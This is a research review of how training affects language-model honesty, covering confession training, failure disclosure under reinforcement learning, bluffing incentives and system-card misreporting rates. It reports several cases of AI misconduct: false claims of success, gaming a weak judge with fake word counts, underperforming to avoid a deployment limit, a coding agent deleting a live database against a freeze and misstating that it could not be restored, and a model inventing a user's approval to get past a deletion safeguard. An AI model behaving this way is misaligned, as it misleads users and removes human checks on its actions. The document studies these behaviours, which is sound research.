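Training a model to give a true answer it would have given anyway, such as that elephants are larger than mice, corrects no lie, so there is no reason to expect more honesty elsewhere. Marks's main evidence is the experiment in which Li and colleagues masked the false answers and trained GPT-4.1 only on truthful replies about inserted errors. The model already gave such replies, and the training did little. Wang and colleagues also trained only on honest replies, but a system prompt had told the model to deceive, so many of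 those replies replaced a lie.

Marks described the effect of the masked version as roughly zero, based on an early report. In the published result, however, detection fell sharply on only two of the four tasks, so training on replies that were already honest may have some benefit.

Training on many questions with correct answers may make a model more accurate, but it shouldn't make the model more honest if the model already answers those questions as truthfully as it can. A clean example can still teach honesty if the model would otherwise have lied, as when the example shows a truthful first answer to a question asked under a system prompt that encourages deception. Developers therefore need to know what their model would have said without the training. For one of their training sets, Casademunt and colleagues kept only the prompts to which Qwen3-32B responded dishonestly by default. Similarly,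 reinforcement learning of confessions may not make a model more honest if it already confesses honestly before training.

Marks's condition may also explain the results for own errors. If GPT-4.1 firmly believes a wrong answer, it is mistaken rather than lying when it defends that answer, so training it to say otherwise does not correct a lie. If it gave the answer only occasionally, it may already be willing to call the answer wrong when asked, which also leaves no lie to correct. Training on either set of own errors would then fail. On this account, training on foreign errors succeeds because it creates the dishonesty itself, by teaching the model to write answers that it knows are false. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to record how the untrained model replies when asked about each of its own errors, then train only on those that it knowingly defends.

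### Models with something to hide

Casademunt and colleagues looked for dishonesty in models that safety researchers had not trained to be dishonest. Language models from Chinese developers often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, or make false statements about them. The same model sometimes answers correctly, which suggests that it has the knowledge and suppresses it.

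The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate questions on such subjects, selected 90 that Qwen3-32B tended to answer inaccurately, and collected over 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1-mini. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models on honesty data unrelated to China and measured the share of these facts that the models mentioned across ten answers to each question. For the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the share rose from 26% to 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them before this fine-tuning.

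Marks's condition predicts this, since the data taught the models to be honest where they would otherwise have deceived. Training on replies written by the Qwen models themselves generally worked better than training on replies written by Western models, so the gain doesn't come from copying a more open model.

But ordinary Alpaca data also made the answers more truthful. It contains little that a model would lie about, so on a strict reading of the condition it shouldn't have helped. The forgetting that Basani and colleagues observed could explain this. Fine-tuning may make a model more truthful by weakening its habit of concealment, without teaching it honesty. Casademunt and colleagues consider this possible and note that filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also made answers more truthful.

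Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Training Qwen on Alpaca questions with new answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2 made it less honest than before. If any further training weakened the censorship, these answers should have helped too. However, the comparison between training sets used only ten questions, so it is weak evidence. Data written to encourage honesty did better than Alpaca, and the difference between the two is a fairer estimate of the honesty data's effect than the full rise from 26% to 73%.

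A model can give more facts in an answer without admitting that its earlier answer was false. Casademunt and colleagues tested for such admissions too, by asking each censored model about its own responses in two ways. When they presented a response as another model's work, the Qwen models classified it almost as well as an uncensored model did. The results were worse when they asked the model directly whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased. Qwen3-32B made more false admissions, and the smaller model admitted to inaccuracy more often after truthful responses than after false ones. This resembles the blind spot that Tsui found with planted errors, where models corrected a mistake in a user's message but missed it in their own.

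Honesty training slightly improved the smaller model's classifications but not Qwen3-32B's. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that training on data full of confessions may make a model confess more often, whether or not its answer was honest. The model that disclosed almost three times as many facts therefore still didn't report its own errors reliably.

### The same effect from true and false answers

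In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) asked whether training on falsehoods makes a model dishonest. They gave 400 blog posts to Qwen 2.5 32B and had it argue for the most convincing conclusion about each blogger's gender. Its conclusions were wrong 29% of the time.

They made two pairs of training sets from this reasoning. In the first pair, one set held the arguments that reached the right answer and the other held those that reached the wrong one. Both sets in the second pair used only the 284 correct cases, but one reversed the final answer while leaving the argument unchanged. They then asked the trained models Casademunt and colleagues' 90 questions and had Claude judge how often the answers adopted the Chinese government's framing.

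All four training sets reduced that framing by about 14 percentage points, whether their answers were true or false. Africa and Pfau found the same result with another model, Gemma 3 27B, and other training methods gave broadly similar results.

A 14-point improvement on this test is not by itself evidence that a model has learned to be honest, because training on wrong guesses about bloggers produces the same improvement. Studies of honesty training need a comparison with equally long training on unrelated data, and ideally also on data with the labels reversed. Li and colleagues came closest to the label-reversal check when they reversed 10% of their replies, and the labels did matter in that case.

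The result fits Marks's condition fairly well, because training on correct guesses about an author does not correct a lie, and a wrong guess that the model believes is a mistake rather than a lie. For a harder test, Africa and Pfau selected 34 cases in which the model had argued persuasively for the wrong gender. In 74% of them, a simple classifier could identify the right gender from the model's internal states, so the model often had information that contradicted its answer. Of the training versions, only the one using these cases increased the government framing, as one would expect if practising statements it knows to be false makes a model less honest. But the effect was weak and came from 34 examples, and the model lied no more often than before on the MASK benchmark, which tests honesty under pressure.

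## Reinforcement learning and whether models report their failures

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so a model that has learned to admit failure could keep or lose that habit. Feng and colleagues repeated this kind of training many times and found the result varied widely from run to run. Researchers at OpenAI instead rewarded the model's report of its failures.

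### The same training, twenty times

In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports. To make each report, they gave a model a target it couldn't reach, stopped its search after at least eight attempts and added a short ending that admitted the failure. These reports differ from the admission examples of self-report fine-tuning because no user asks for them.

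They then trained the model for 300 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average. Only correct answers earned a reward. They repeated the training 20 times, changing the order of the problems and the random sampling, and tested each trained model on 20 problems where the starting model had failed and reported its failure.

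Across runs, the final solve rate ranged from 0.340 to 0.490, while the final disclosure rate ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. The average disclosure rate changed little, from 0.677 before this training to 0.628 after it, with ten runs ending above the starting model and ten below. A run's solve rate did not predict its disclosure rate.

If a model solves 40 of 100 problems and never reports a correct answer as a failure, 47% of its answers without a failure report are correct at the lowest of these disclosure rates, and 87% are correct at the highest. Its accuracy score would be the same in both cases.

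The choice of test problems doesn't explain the spread in disclosure rates across runs, since the rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.88 on 80 other problems. Differences in how models word their admissions explain some of it. The main measure is based on phrases such as "unable to find", and counting a wider range of admissions cut the standard deviation from 18.5 to 11.3 points.

The results for other models and tasks are less uniform:

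| Model and task | Runs | Disclosure rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.26–0.90 | 0.34–0.49 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.07–0.90 | 0.38–0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0.00–0.99 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.00–0.77 | 0.15–0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 0.06–0.63 | 0.30–0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, trained with PPO | 8 | 0.67–0.81 | 0.23–0.26 |

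The 32B model was not fine-tuned on failure reports and reported failures only because it was prompted to, so the instability doesn't depend on that fine-tuning. But the two larger models also varied considerably in how many problems they solved, which makes their results harder to interpret. The spread was much smaller with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Brief tests of Phi-4 and of a Qwen model distilled from a reasoning model, with three runs each, showed no large spread either.

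Models may report their failures less often with longer training, even if the average is steady after 300 steps. Three of the 1.5B models were trained for 600 steps and ended with disclosure rates of 0.039, 0 and 0, although by the broadest measure they still admitted 10% to 22% of their failures. Disclosure rates for five 7B models trained for as long ranged from 0 to 0.918.

### Silence and false claims of success

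A model that doesn't disclose a failure may just submit a wrong answer, or it may also claim the answer is right. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the target is 10. The model calculates 18 − 5 = 13 and 13 − 3 = 10, writes "Yes!", and repeats the calculation as a check. It then submits 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15 and uses the 5 twice.

Across the 20 runs of the 1.5B model, such false claims made up 9% to 28% of failures, averaging 18%. Silent wrong answers averaged 14%. For the 7B model, false claims ranged from 2% to 59%. Feng and colleagues avoid calling any of this behavior lying.

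A wrong answer earns nothing whether the model admits the failure or makes a false claim, so the reward favors neither. This may be why the average stayed roughly level in the main experiment. A user who believed the model's claims would change that balance, but in this training only a program reads the answer.

### Rounding errors and restarts

Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Feng and colleagues used this to disturb training without changing what it rewards. They processed the 32 answers in each training step in six ways, from one at a time to all at once, and kept the problems and the random seed the same. In exact arithmetic, all six ways would produce the same update to the model.

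The six runs ended with disclosure rates from 0.186 to 0.848 and solve rates from 0.327 to 0.463. When the researchers repeated a run without changing anything, they got exactly the same result all five times, so the rounding must have caused the difference. Small changes can grow because the model learns from its own output, so an update that slightly alters what it writes also changes the text used for the next update.

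Another test shows that a run's final disclosure rate isn't yet determined halfway through training. The researchers restored the complete state of training at step 150 and changed only the random choices in the answers that followed. Ten continuations from that state ended with disclosure rates between 0.112 and 0.880, and solve rates between 0.46 and 0.72. This was the most extreme case. In each of the three other tests of this kind that measured disclosure, the highest and lowest rates differed by 27 to 36 percentage points.

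In one comparison, switching from one type of graphics processor to another lowered the final disclosure rate from 0.787 to 0.204. A developer who trains one model and finds that it reports most of its failures therefore can't conclude that the training recipe is the reason, because the same recipe on different hardware might produce a model that reports few of them.

### Checking, starting a report and completing it

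To report a failure, a model has to check its answer, begin a report and complete the admission, and any of these steps can fail on its own. In small number-grid puzzles, the models rarely made a proper check until the researchers added examples of checking to the training data. In Countdown, the models nearly always reached a point where a report could begin, but they differed in what they wrote next.

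Feng and colleagues therefore cut off failed solutions at that point and tried several ways of prompting a report. Letting the models continue with nothing added raised the average admission rate from 0.71 to 0.76. Inserting a paragraph break, which always came before the report in the fine-tuning examples, raised it to 0.83 and roughly halved the spread between runs. Adding a statement that a verifier had found the answer incorrect brought no clear further gain. Supplying the first two words of the report raised admissions by 14 points more than the paragraph break alone.

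So these models needed a cue to start the report more than they needed evidence that they had failed. Similarly, in Tsui's result, adding "Wait" led models to correct errors they otherwise left uncorrected. But the cue here, a paragraph break, is a pattern from this particular training set, and the models would have written one at that point less than once in a thousand times. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models that reported nothing had already detected their errors. A model might also respond differently to an inserted verdict than to a conclusion it had reached itself.

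### A polite phrase that is just as unstable

Reporting failure might be unstable because models find it hard to recognize or admit failure. To test this, Feng and colleagues taught the model to write "Thanks for the question." in half of its answers, whether or not the answer was right. After reinforcement learning, the 20 resulting models used the phrase anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time.

The next experiment added a rule for when the phrase should appear. Each prompt ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the fine-tuning examples included the phrase only after A. This time, 19 of the 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training, and the other followed it almost perfectly. Behaviour seems to drift when neither the reward nor a clear cue determines when it should occur, whether or not it relates to honesty.

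Failure reports follow a rule, but the model has to work out whether it applies. That can't be the whole explanation, because a polite closing sentence that followed only solved problems was fairly stable, appearing in 80% to 100% of cases. One difference is that the closing sentence, unlike a failure report, comes with answers that earn a reward. GRPO adjusts the probability of every token in an answer according to the answer's score, so it makes the report less likely along with the mistake.

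In a first test with three pairs of runs, shielding the report from the adjustment raised disclosure by 19 points on average. But in three larger experiments with 15 to 20 pairs each, the average changes were +5, +5 and −1 points, none distinguishable from zero. Shielding also didn't reliably make the runs more alike. The discouragement can affect reporting, but it doesn't explain why the runs differ so much.

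### A penalty that steadies disclosure

If a model already reports its failures, a developer can try to keep it from changing. Feng and colleagues did this with a penalty on every token of an incorrect but well-formed answer:

$$\beta\,(\rho - \ln\rho - 1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives the token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ is 0.04. The expression in brackets is zero if the two probabilities are equal, 0.31 if the model in training gives the token half its former probability, and 6.7 if it gives the token a tenth. SCoRe used a similar penalty to keep first attempts close to the starting model's.

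| Setting | Pairs of runs | Spread of disclosure, as a share of the spread without the penalty | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 47% | −6.0 points |
| 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 30% | −8.3 points |
| 7B, Countdown | 19 | 32% | +6.9 points |

The penalty made disclosure rates more consistent across runs in all three settings, but it lowered the small model's accuracy. Some of this consistency comes from slower learning, because runs without the penalty also had more similar disclosure rates earlier in training, when they solved about as many problems as the penalized runs did at the end. The standard deviation of the unpenalized runs' disclosure rates was 13.9 points at that earlier stage and 18.9 at step 300, compared with 8.9 for the penalized runs.

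It isn't clear that a developer could avoid the loss of accuracy by applying the penalty only to the report. When the researchers applied it to the last part of the answer, or to the 16 tokens around the point where a report could begin, the spread didn't shrink detectably. Applying it only to the failed reasoning worked about as well as the full penalty and reduced accuracy by about as much. The reward pushes the model to change that same reasoning, which may be why the penalty both steadied reports and slowed learning. These regions differ greatly in length, though, so the penalty on the report may just have been too weak.

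The effect on honesty also differed between the two models. For the 1.5B model, the average disclosure rate hardly changed, and false claims of success stayed at 18% of failures. For the 7B model, the penalty raised average disclosure from 0.32 to 0.80 on the main measure. On a broader classification of how failures ended, silent wrong answers fell from 21% to 2% and false claims of success from 27% to 14%, so the model presented most of its remaining undisclosed failures as successes.

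### How much to pay for an honest report

An alternative is to reward accurate reports directly, but this can fail if it starts too late. In Feng and colleagues' tests with programming tasks, the reward had no effect once the model had stopped reporting failures altogether.

The size of the reward matters too. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which the scorer could test, or answer "correct", which the scorer accepted without a test. A model that couldn't easily find the bug could therefore bluff by calling the program correct.

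Let $b$ be the payment for "correct", $r$ the payment for a confirmed bug, and $p$ the chance that the model's example of a bug holds up. On a buggy program, the bluff earns $b$ for certain and the honest answer earns $pr$ on average. Honesty should then survive if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One of the coding models had a $p$ of 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked verdict. The rule worked well as a sufficient condition. In seven combinations of model and task, no run above the threshold ended in bluffing, though some came close to it early on. Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest because the model got better at finding bugs before bluffing became dominant.

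Too large a reward caused a different problem. With $pr/b$ at 2, both coding models judged correct programs about as well as before. With the ratio at 3, they recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs and called most of the rest buggy. Training raises the probability of the word "buggy" in general, including for programs that have no bug. The models were judging other people's code, but a developer who rewarded admissions too heavily could expect false admissions for the same reason.

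Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal states of a model that had learned to bluff on a simpler logic task. A classifier they had fitted to the model's internal states before training could still identify the correct verdict afterward. The reward had changed what the model reported without removing the information that contradicted its reports.

### Confessions with a separate reward

Combining the rewards for answers and reports into one total can encourage errors. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 1 point for accurately reporting whether its answer is right. On a hard problem, it has a 20% chance of being right, and it reports accurately only 70% of the time because it can't reliably judge its answers. A sincere attempt earns 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 points on average. A deliberately wrong answer earns 1 point because it is easy to report accurately, so training on the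 total would favour failing on purpose.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way around this. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

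In the example above, the answer would then earn 0.2 points for a sincere attempt and 0 for a deliberate failure, whatever the confession said, so the model would have no incentive to fail on purpose. SCoRe prevents deliberate first-attempt errors in the same way, by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. Separate rewards also remove the incentive to hide failures, which the model would learn to do if admitting them lowered the answer's score.

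*Self-report* training and confession training separate the rewards, but both adjust the same weights that produce ordinary answers, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out, so either could still affect those answers. *Split Personality Training* instead proposes training honest reporting into a LoRA adapter that developers switch off while the model writes its main answer.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and invented facts. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. Taken literally, this is a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour that the model confessed depends on how often it misbehaved. It failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

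A confession also doesn't correct what the user has been told. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't reliably count words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, apparently to satisfy the grader. In its confession, it reported that it hadn't met this requirement. A user who saw only the letter would still have read false word counts. OpenAI presents confessions as a tool for monitoring and says they don't prevent bad behaviour.

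### Training with a judge that the model can fool

The word-count task comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The judge counted words badly, and the model learned to exploit this. The weak judge rated its answers increasingly highly, while a stronger judge found them getting worse. But the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

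Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model can usually earn the reward for confessing more easily by telling the truth than by fooling the judge. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average. If a false denial would also get past the confession judge 50% of the time, an honest confession earns more than a denial as long as the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time. An honest confession should be easy to get accepted, since the model can show exactly how it tricked the tests.

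The argument depends on what the judge can understand. A critic of the method imagined subtle tampering that the judge would notice on its own only 0.1% of the time. If the model explained the tampering, the judge might have a 5% chance of misunderstanding and lowering the confession's score. The model would then get more reward by confessing a few minor faults and leaving out the tampering. A member of OpenAI's team replied that they were exploring judges with more computing time and heavy penalties for leaving out tampering. Such penalties can work only if the judge, or someone who planted the opportunity to cheat, discovers some of the omitted tampering.

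The experiment also lacked a control run that kept the same reward for answers but left out confession training. Wu expected confessions to be much less accurate in such a run. Marks expected no decline and thought accuracy might rise, because in some unpublished experiments a model that had learned to cheat had become better at recognizing cheating. Without this control, the experiment shows that confessions can improve while answers deteriorate, but not how much the confession reward contributed to the improvement.

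### Honesty or thoroughness?

Marks also questioned whether confession training had made the model more honest. Before this training, GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well when asked, and the tests gave it a reason to misbehave in its answers but no clear reason to lie about them afterwards. Marks believes honesty training needs dishonest behavior to correct, and in this case there may have been none.

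The team's analysis supports this. They examined the trained model's mistaken confessions and found nothing that it had left out on purpose. Almost all the omissions came from unclear instructions or errors the model hadn't noticed. At Marks's suggestion, they also checked the model's mistaken confessions from before training, and again found no intentional omissions.

Marks first suspected that the model had improved because it had learned the preferences of the judge used in training. Barak and Wu answered that the tests were unlike the training tasks and used a different judge, which checked whether the confession mentioned one specific kind of misbehaviour. Marks accepted this and suggested instead that the trained model was more thorough. Wu thought that might be right but wouldn't rule out that the model had also become more honest. Wu also mentioned that length might explain the improvement,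 because the training judge tended to favour longer confessions, and these are more likely to contain something that counts as an admission. False admissions had risen slightly on some tests, which fits this explanation.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Confessions changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often said outright that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. This fits Marks's explanation, since a model that checks its work more carefully has less reason to be unsure. It would also fit a model that had been claiming to be unsure to avoid admitting violations, but that is less likely because no intentional omissions were found.

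In one test, however, the model was less likely to confess fully after training. The task gave it a motive to do badly on purpose by saying that a score above 50% would stop its deployment. Barak and colleagues describe most of the incomplete confessions as borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. But the motive is the most important part of the confession for someone checking whether a model can be trusted.

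These results come from two rounds of training. Feng and colleagues found differences between identical runs, so it would be useful to know how much confessions vary when the training is repeated. An explicit reward for honesty might make them vary less, as the explicit marker did for the polite phrase, but nobody has reported that test.

### A small replication

An independent researcher repeated the word-count experiment with Qwen3-8B. The model had to write five sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a smaller Qwen model judged the answers. After 100 training steps, the model's confessions had become more truthful, even though it still met the length requirements only 10% of the time.

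The replication is weaker support for the original claim than it seems. A program that counted the words scored the confessions, so the replication didn't test whether a judge that can be fooled is good enough. The model also didn't learn to write false word counts on its own during training, so the researcher told it in the prompt to put a count after each sentence. It gave the requested number regardless of the real one 95% of the time at the start of training and 81% of the time by the end. The false counts may often have been honest mistakes.

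In a further test, the researcher told models without confession training to number every word before confessing, and most of the false confessions disappeared. Larger models were more likely to count the words without being told. At this scale, at least, the models mainly failed to confess because they hadn't checked.

The researcher also tested the trained model with prompts that pressured it to claim success. Its confessions stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers or warned that failed answers would count against it. When the prompt ordered it to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures, and confession training did not change that figure.

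## What released systems do when they are wrong

Before releasing a model, developers test it and publish many of the results in a report called a system card. Recent cards give the rates at which models misreport their own work. These rates come closest to showing what a released model does after it fails, but they were measured on test and training tasks and vary greatly by task.

### False reports about finished work

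Anthropic used an automated classifier to search reinforcement learning episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On the same set of training environments, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.16% to 0.30% for more recent models and 0.18% for Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026). Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards.

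The true rates are probably higher, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear cases. The rates are also percentages of all episodes, including those in which the model succeeded and had nothing to admit. If a model failed in a fifth of its episodes and made all its false reports in those episodes, a rate of 0.18% would mean that it misreported 0.9% of its failures. Calculating a disclosure rate would also require knowing how often the model failed and said nothing.

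On a different test, Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the earlier card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sonnet's rate on this test is about 140 times its rate in the training episodes. The test probably concentrates on work with problems that a summary could hide, while most training episodes may contain no such problems. Newer models did better on both measures, but neither percentage is an estimate of how often a user will receive a false report.

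Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model, in which one model set up the situation and another scored the response. Mythos 5.1 made false claims of completing tasks less often than earlier models did, but it scored about the same as other recent models on a separate scale for failing to disclose bad or lazy work.

Honesty about finished work doesn't guarantee honesty in other situations either. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was honest in 95.4% of cases on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, compared with 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to make false claims when it judged the harm to be low.

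### Unfinished work and skipped checks

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 real sessions from internal use of Mythos 5. The recurring problems included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. A model that skips a check may miss an error and therefore not report it. Presenting a guess as a fact misleads the user about how well supported the claim is, even if the guess is right.

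Models also stop early. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, reports from a later system card that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for developers whose agent ends its turn before the work is done. Stopping early isn't dishonest if the model says it has stopped, but we can't tell from the 63% figure alone whether Mythos 5.2 said so.

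### Models that notice the test

A model might report its failures more faithfully when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion in its models' internal states during the simulated sessions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. It also points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

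OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publishing it, noting that a system isn't shown to be reliable across settings just because no failures were observed. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Without that information, outsiders can't easily tell whether two developers' honesty figures measure the same thing.

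### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Independent tests allow a fairer comparison between developers. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in many subjects and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, rather than declined ones, among the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The newer GPT-6.2 models did no better, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

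These percentages leave out the questions a model gets right, so they can make a knowledgeable model look worse than it is. The next table converts them into outcomes per 100 questions. The overall AA-Omniscience score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it answered about 65% correctly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that were right |
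|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but about one in five of the answers it gives is wrong. It might suit someone who can easily check the answers, but someone who has to rely on them would do better with Gemini.

The benchmark measures whether a model abstains before making an error, but not whether it would admit the error afterwards, because the test ends with the first answer. GPT-6.2 Astra might guess often but retract its guesses as soon as a user asks about them, while Gemini 4 Carbon might defend all five of its wrong answers. A developer could also lower the hallucination rate by rewarding a model for declining to answer, without training it on any corrections or admissions of error.

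Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a tendency to guess, but the rate also counts wrong answers that a model has high confidence in.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had been building an application with the agent and posting publicly about the experience. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced measures to separate development databases from live ones.

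Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts. Lemkin said the agent had ignored a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. In the screenshots, the agent wrote that it had run a database command without permission, had "panicked", and had destroyed records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function and reported that it worked. Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing data and misreporting test results earlier in the project.

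The company's confirmation establishes that the deletion happened. The screenshots are good evidence of what the agent wrote, but not of why it wrote it. If Lemkin's account is right, the agent's statement about restoring the data was false, but the agent may have assumed that the function wouldn't work. Its remark about panicking deserves even less weight as an explanation, because a language model can produce a plausible human motive for its behaviour without having any access to the real cause.

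On the available evidence, the agent admitted the most serious part of its error in dramatic terms but wrongly said that nobody could undo it, although people often cite the incident as a case of an AI lying about a mistake. A user who trusted the apparently frank confession would have given up on recovering the data.

A more recent case is better documented because the developer had the full transcript. During internal use at Anthropic, a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before Fable 5.1 could delete a job to free computing power for an experiment, so the model made up a quotation from the user approving the deletion. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Even a rate this low matters in a heavily used system, particularly when the false statement removes the human check on an action that may be hard to undo.

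### Giving up right answers

A model can also fail by admitting errors that it hasn't made. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to their answers. Some objections stated only that the answer was wrong, while others added an argument or a citation. The models changed their answers to agree with the objection in 58.2% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.5% and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

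Three-quarters of these models' changes were improvements, but that does not by itself show that they judged the objections well. The percentages are shares of all cases, so the proportion of changes that were improvements depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. To know how far a concession can be trusted, one needs separate rates of change for right and wrong answers. The models are also old by now.

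Abbasloo and Cheng's experiments with Qwen3-8B provide these. Suppose the model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and faces a mistaken objection to each right answer and a correct objection to each wrong one. The table shows how reliably its concessions would indicate real errors, based on the rates Abbasloo and Cheng measured before and after they trained it on objections.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Share of these concessions that are justified |
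|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 31% |
| Trained on objections | 8 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 58% |

When the original model says "You're right, I was wrong," its first answer was probably correct. The trained version corrects fewer of its errors, but its concessions are stronger evidence that its first answer was wrong. If a model conceded equally often whether it was right or wrong, its concessions would be no evidence of an error.

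For the same reason, an admission of error is evidence of honesty only if the model rarely admits to errors it didn't make. Tests that contain only wrong answers, such as Self-Correction Bench, can't measure how often this happens.

Anthropic scores its simulated sessions for sycophancy, which it defines as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Mythos 5.1 did better than previous models. Because the score combines all three behaviors, it doesn't show whether the model apologizes less for things it got right. A developer could test this by challenging equal numbers of right and wrong answers with the same words and publishing how often the model apologizes in each case.

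### What developers ask of their models

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that the standards of a good professional include honesty about what Claude did and didn't do, and about any mistakes it made. Anthropic asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. As cheema notes, it also asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested.

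The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to mislead users through false statements or by deliberately withholding important information, and to be open about their own actions. They also warn against changing factual claims to please a user. For questions with a definite answer, they rank a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

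By that ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra should decline to answer more often than it does, unless it estimates that most of its guesses are right. These documents are useful for deciding what counts as a failure, but they are poor evidence of how models behave. For example, Fable 5.1 invented a user's approval despite the constitution's guidance on owning mistakes.

### Why these observations can't be traced to correction data

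Outsiders can't tell how much of this behaviour comes from training on corrections. Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, followed by post-training towards the values in the constitution. Anthropic gives no amounts in that description for clean examples, error-correction traces or admission examples. *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods of the preceding models as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary for the next models.

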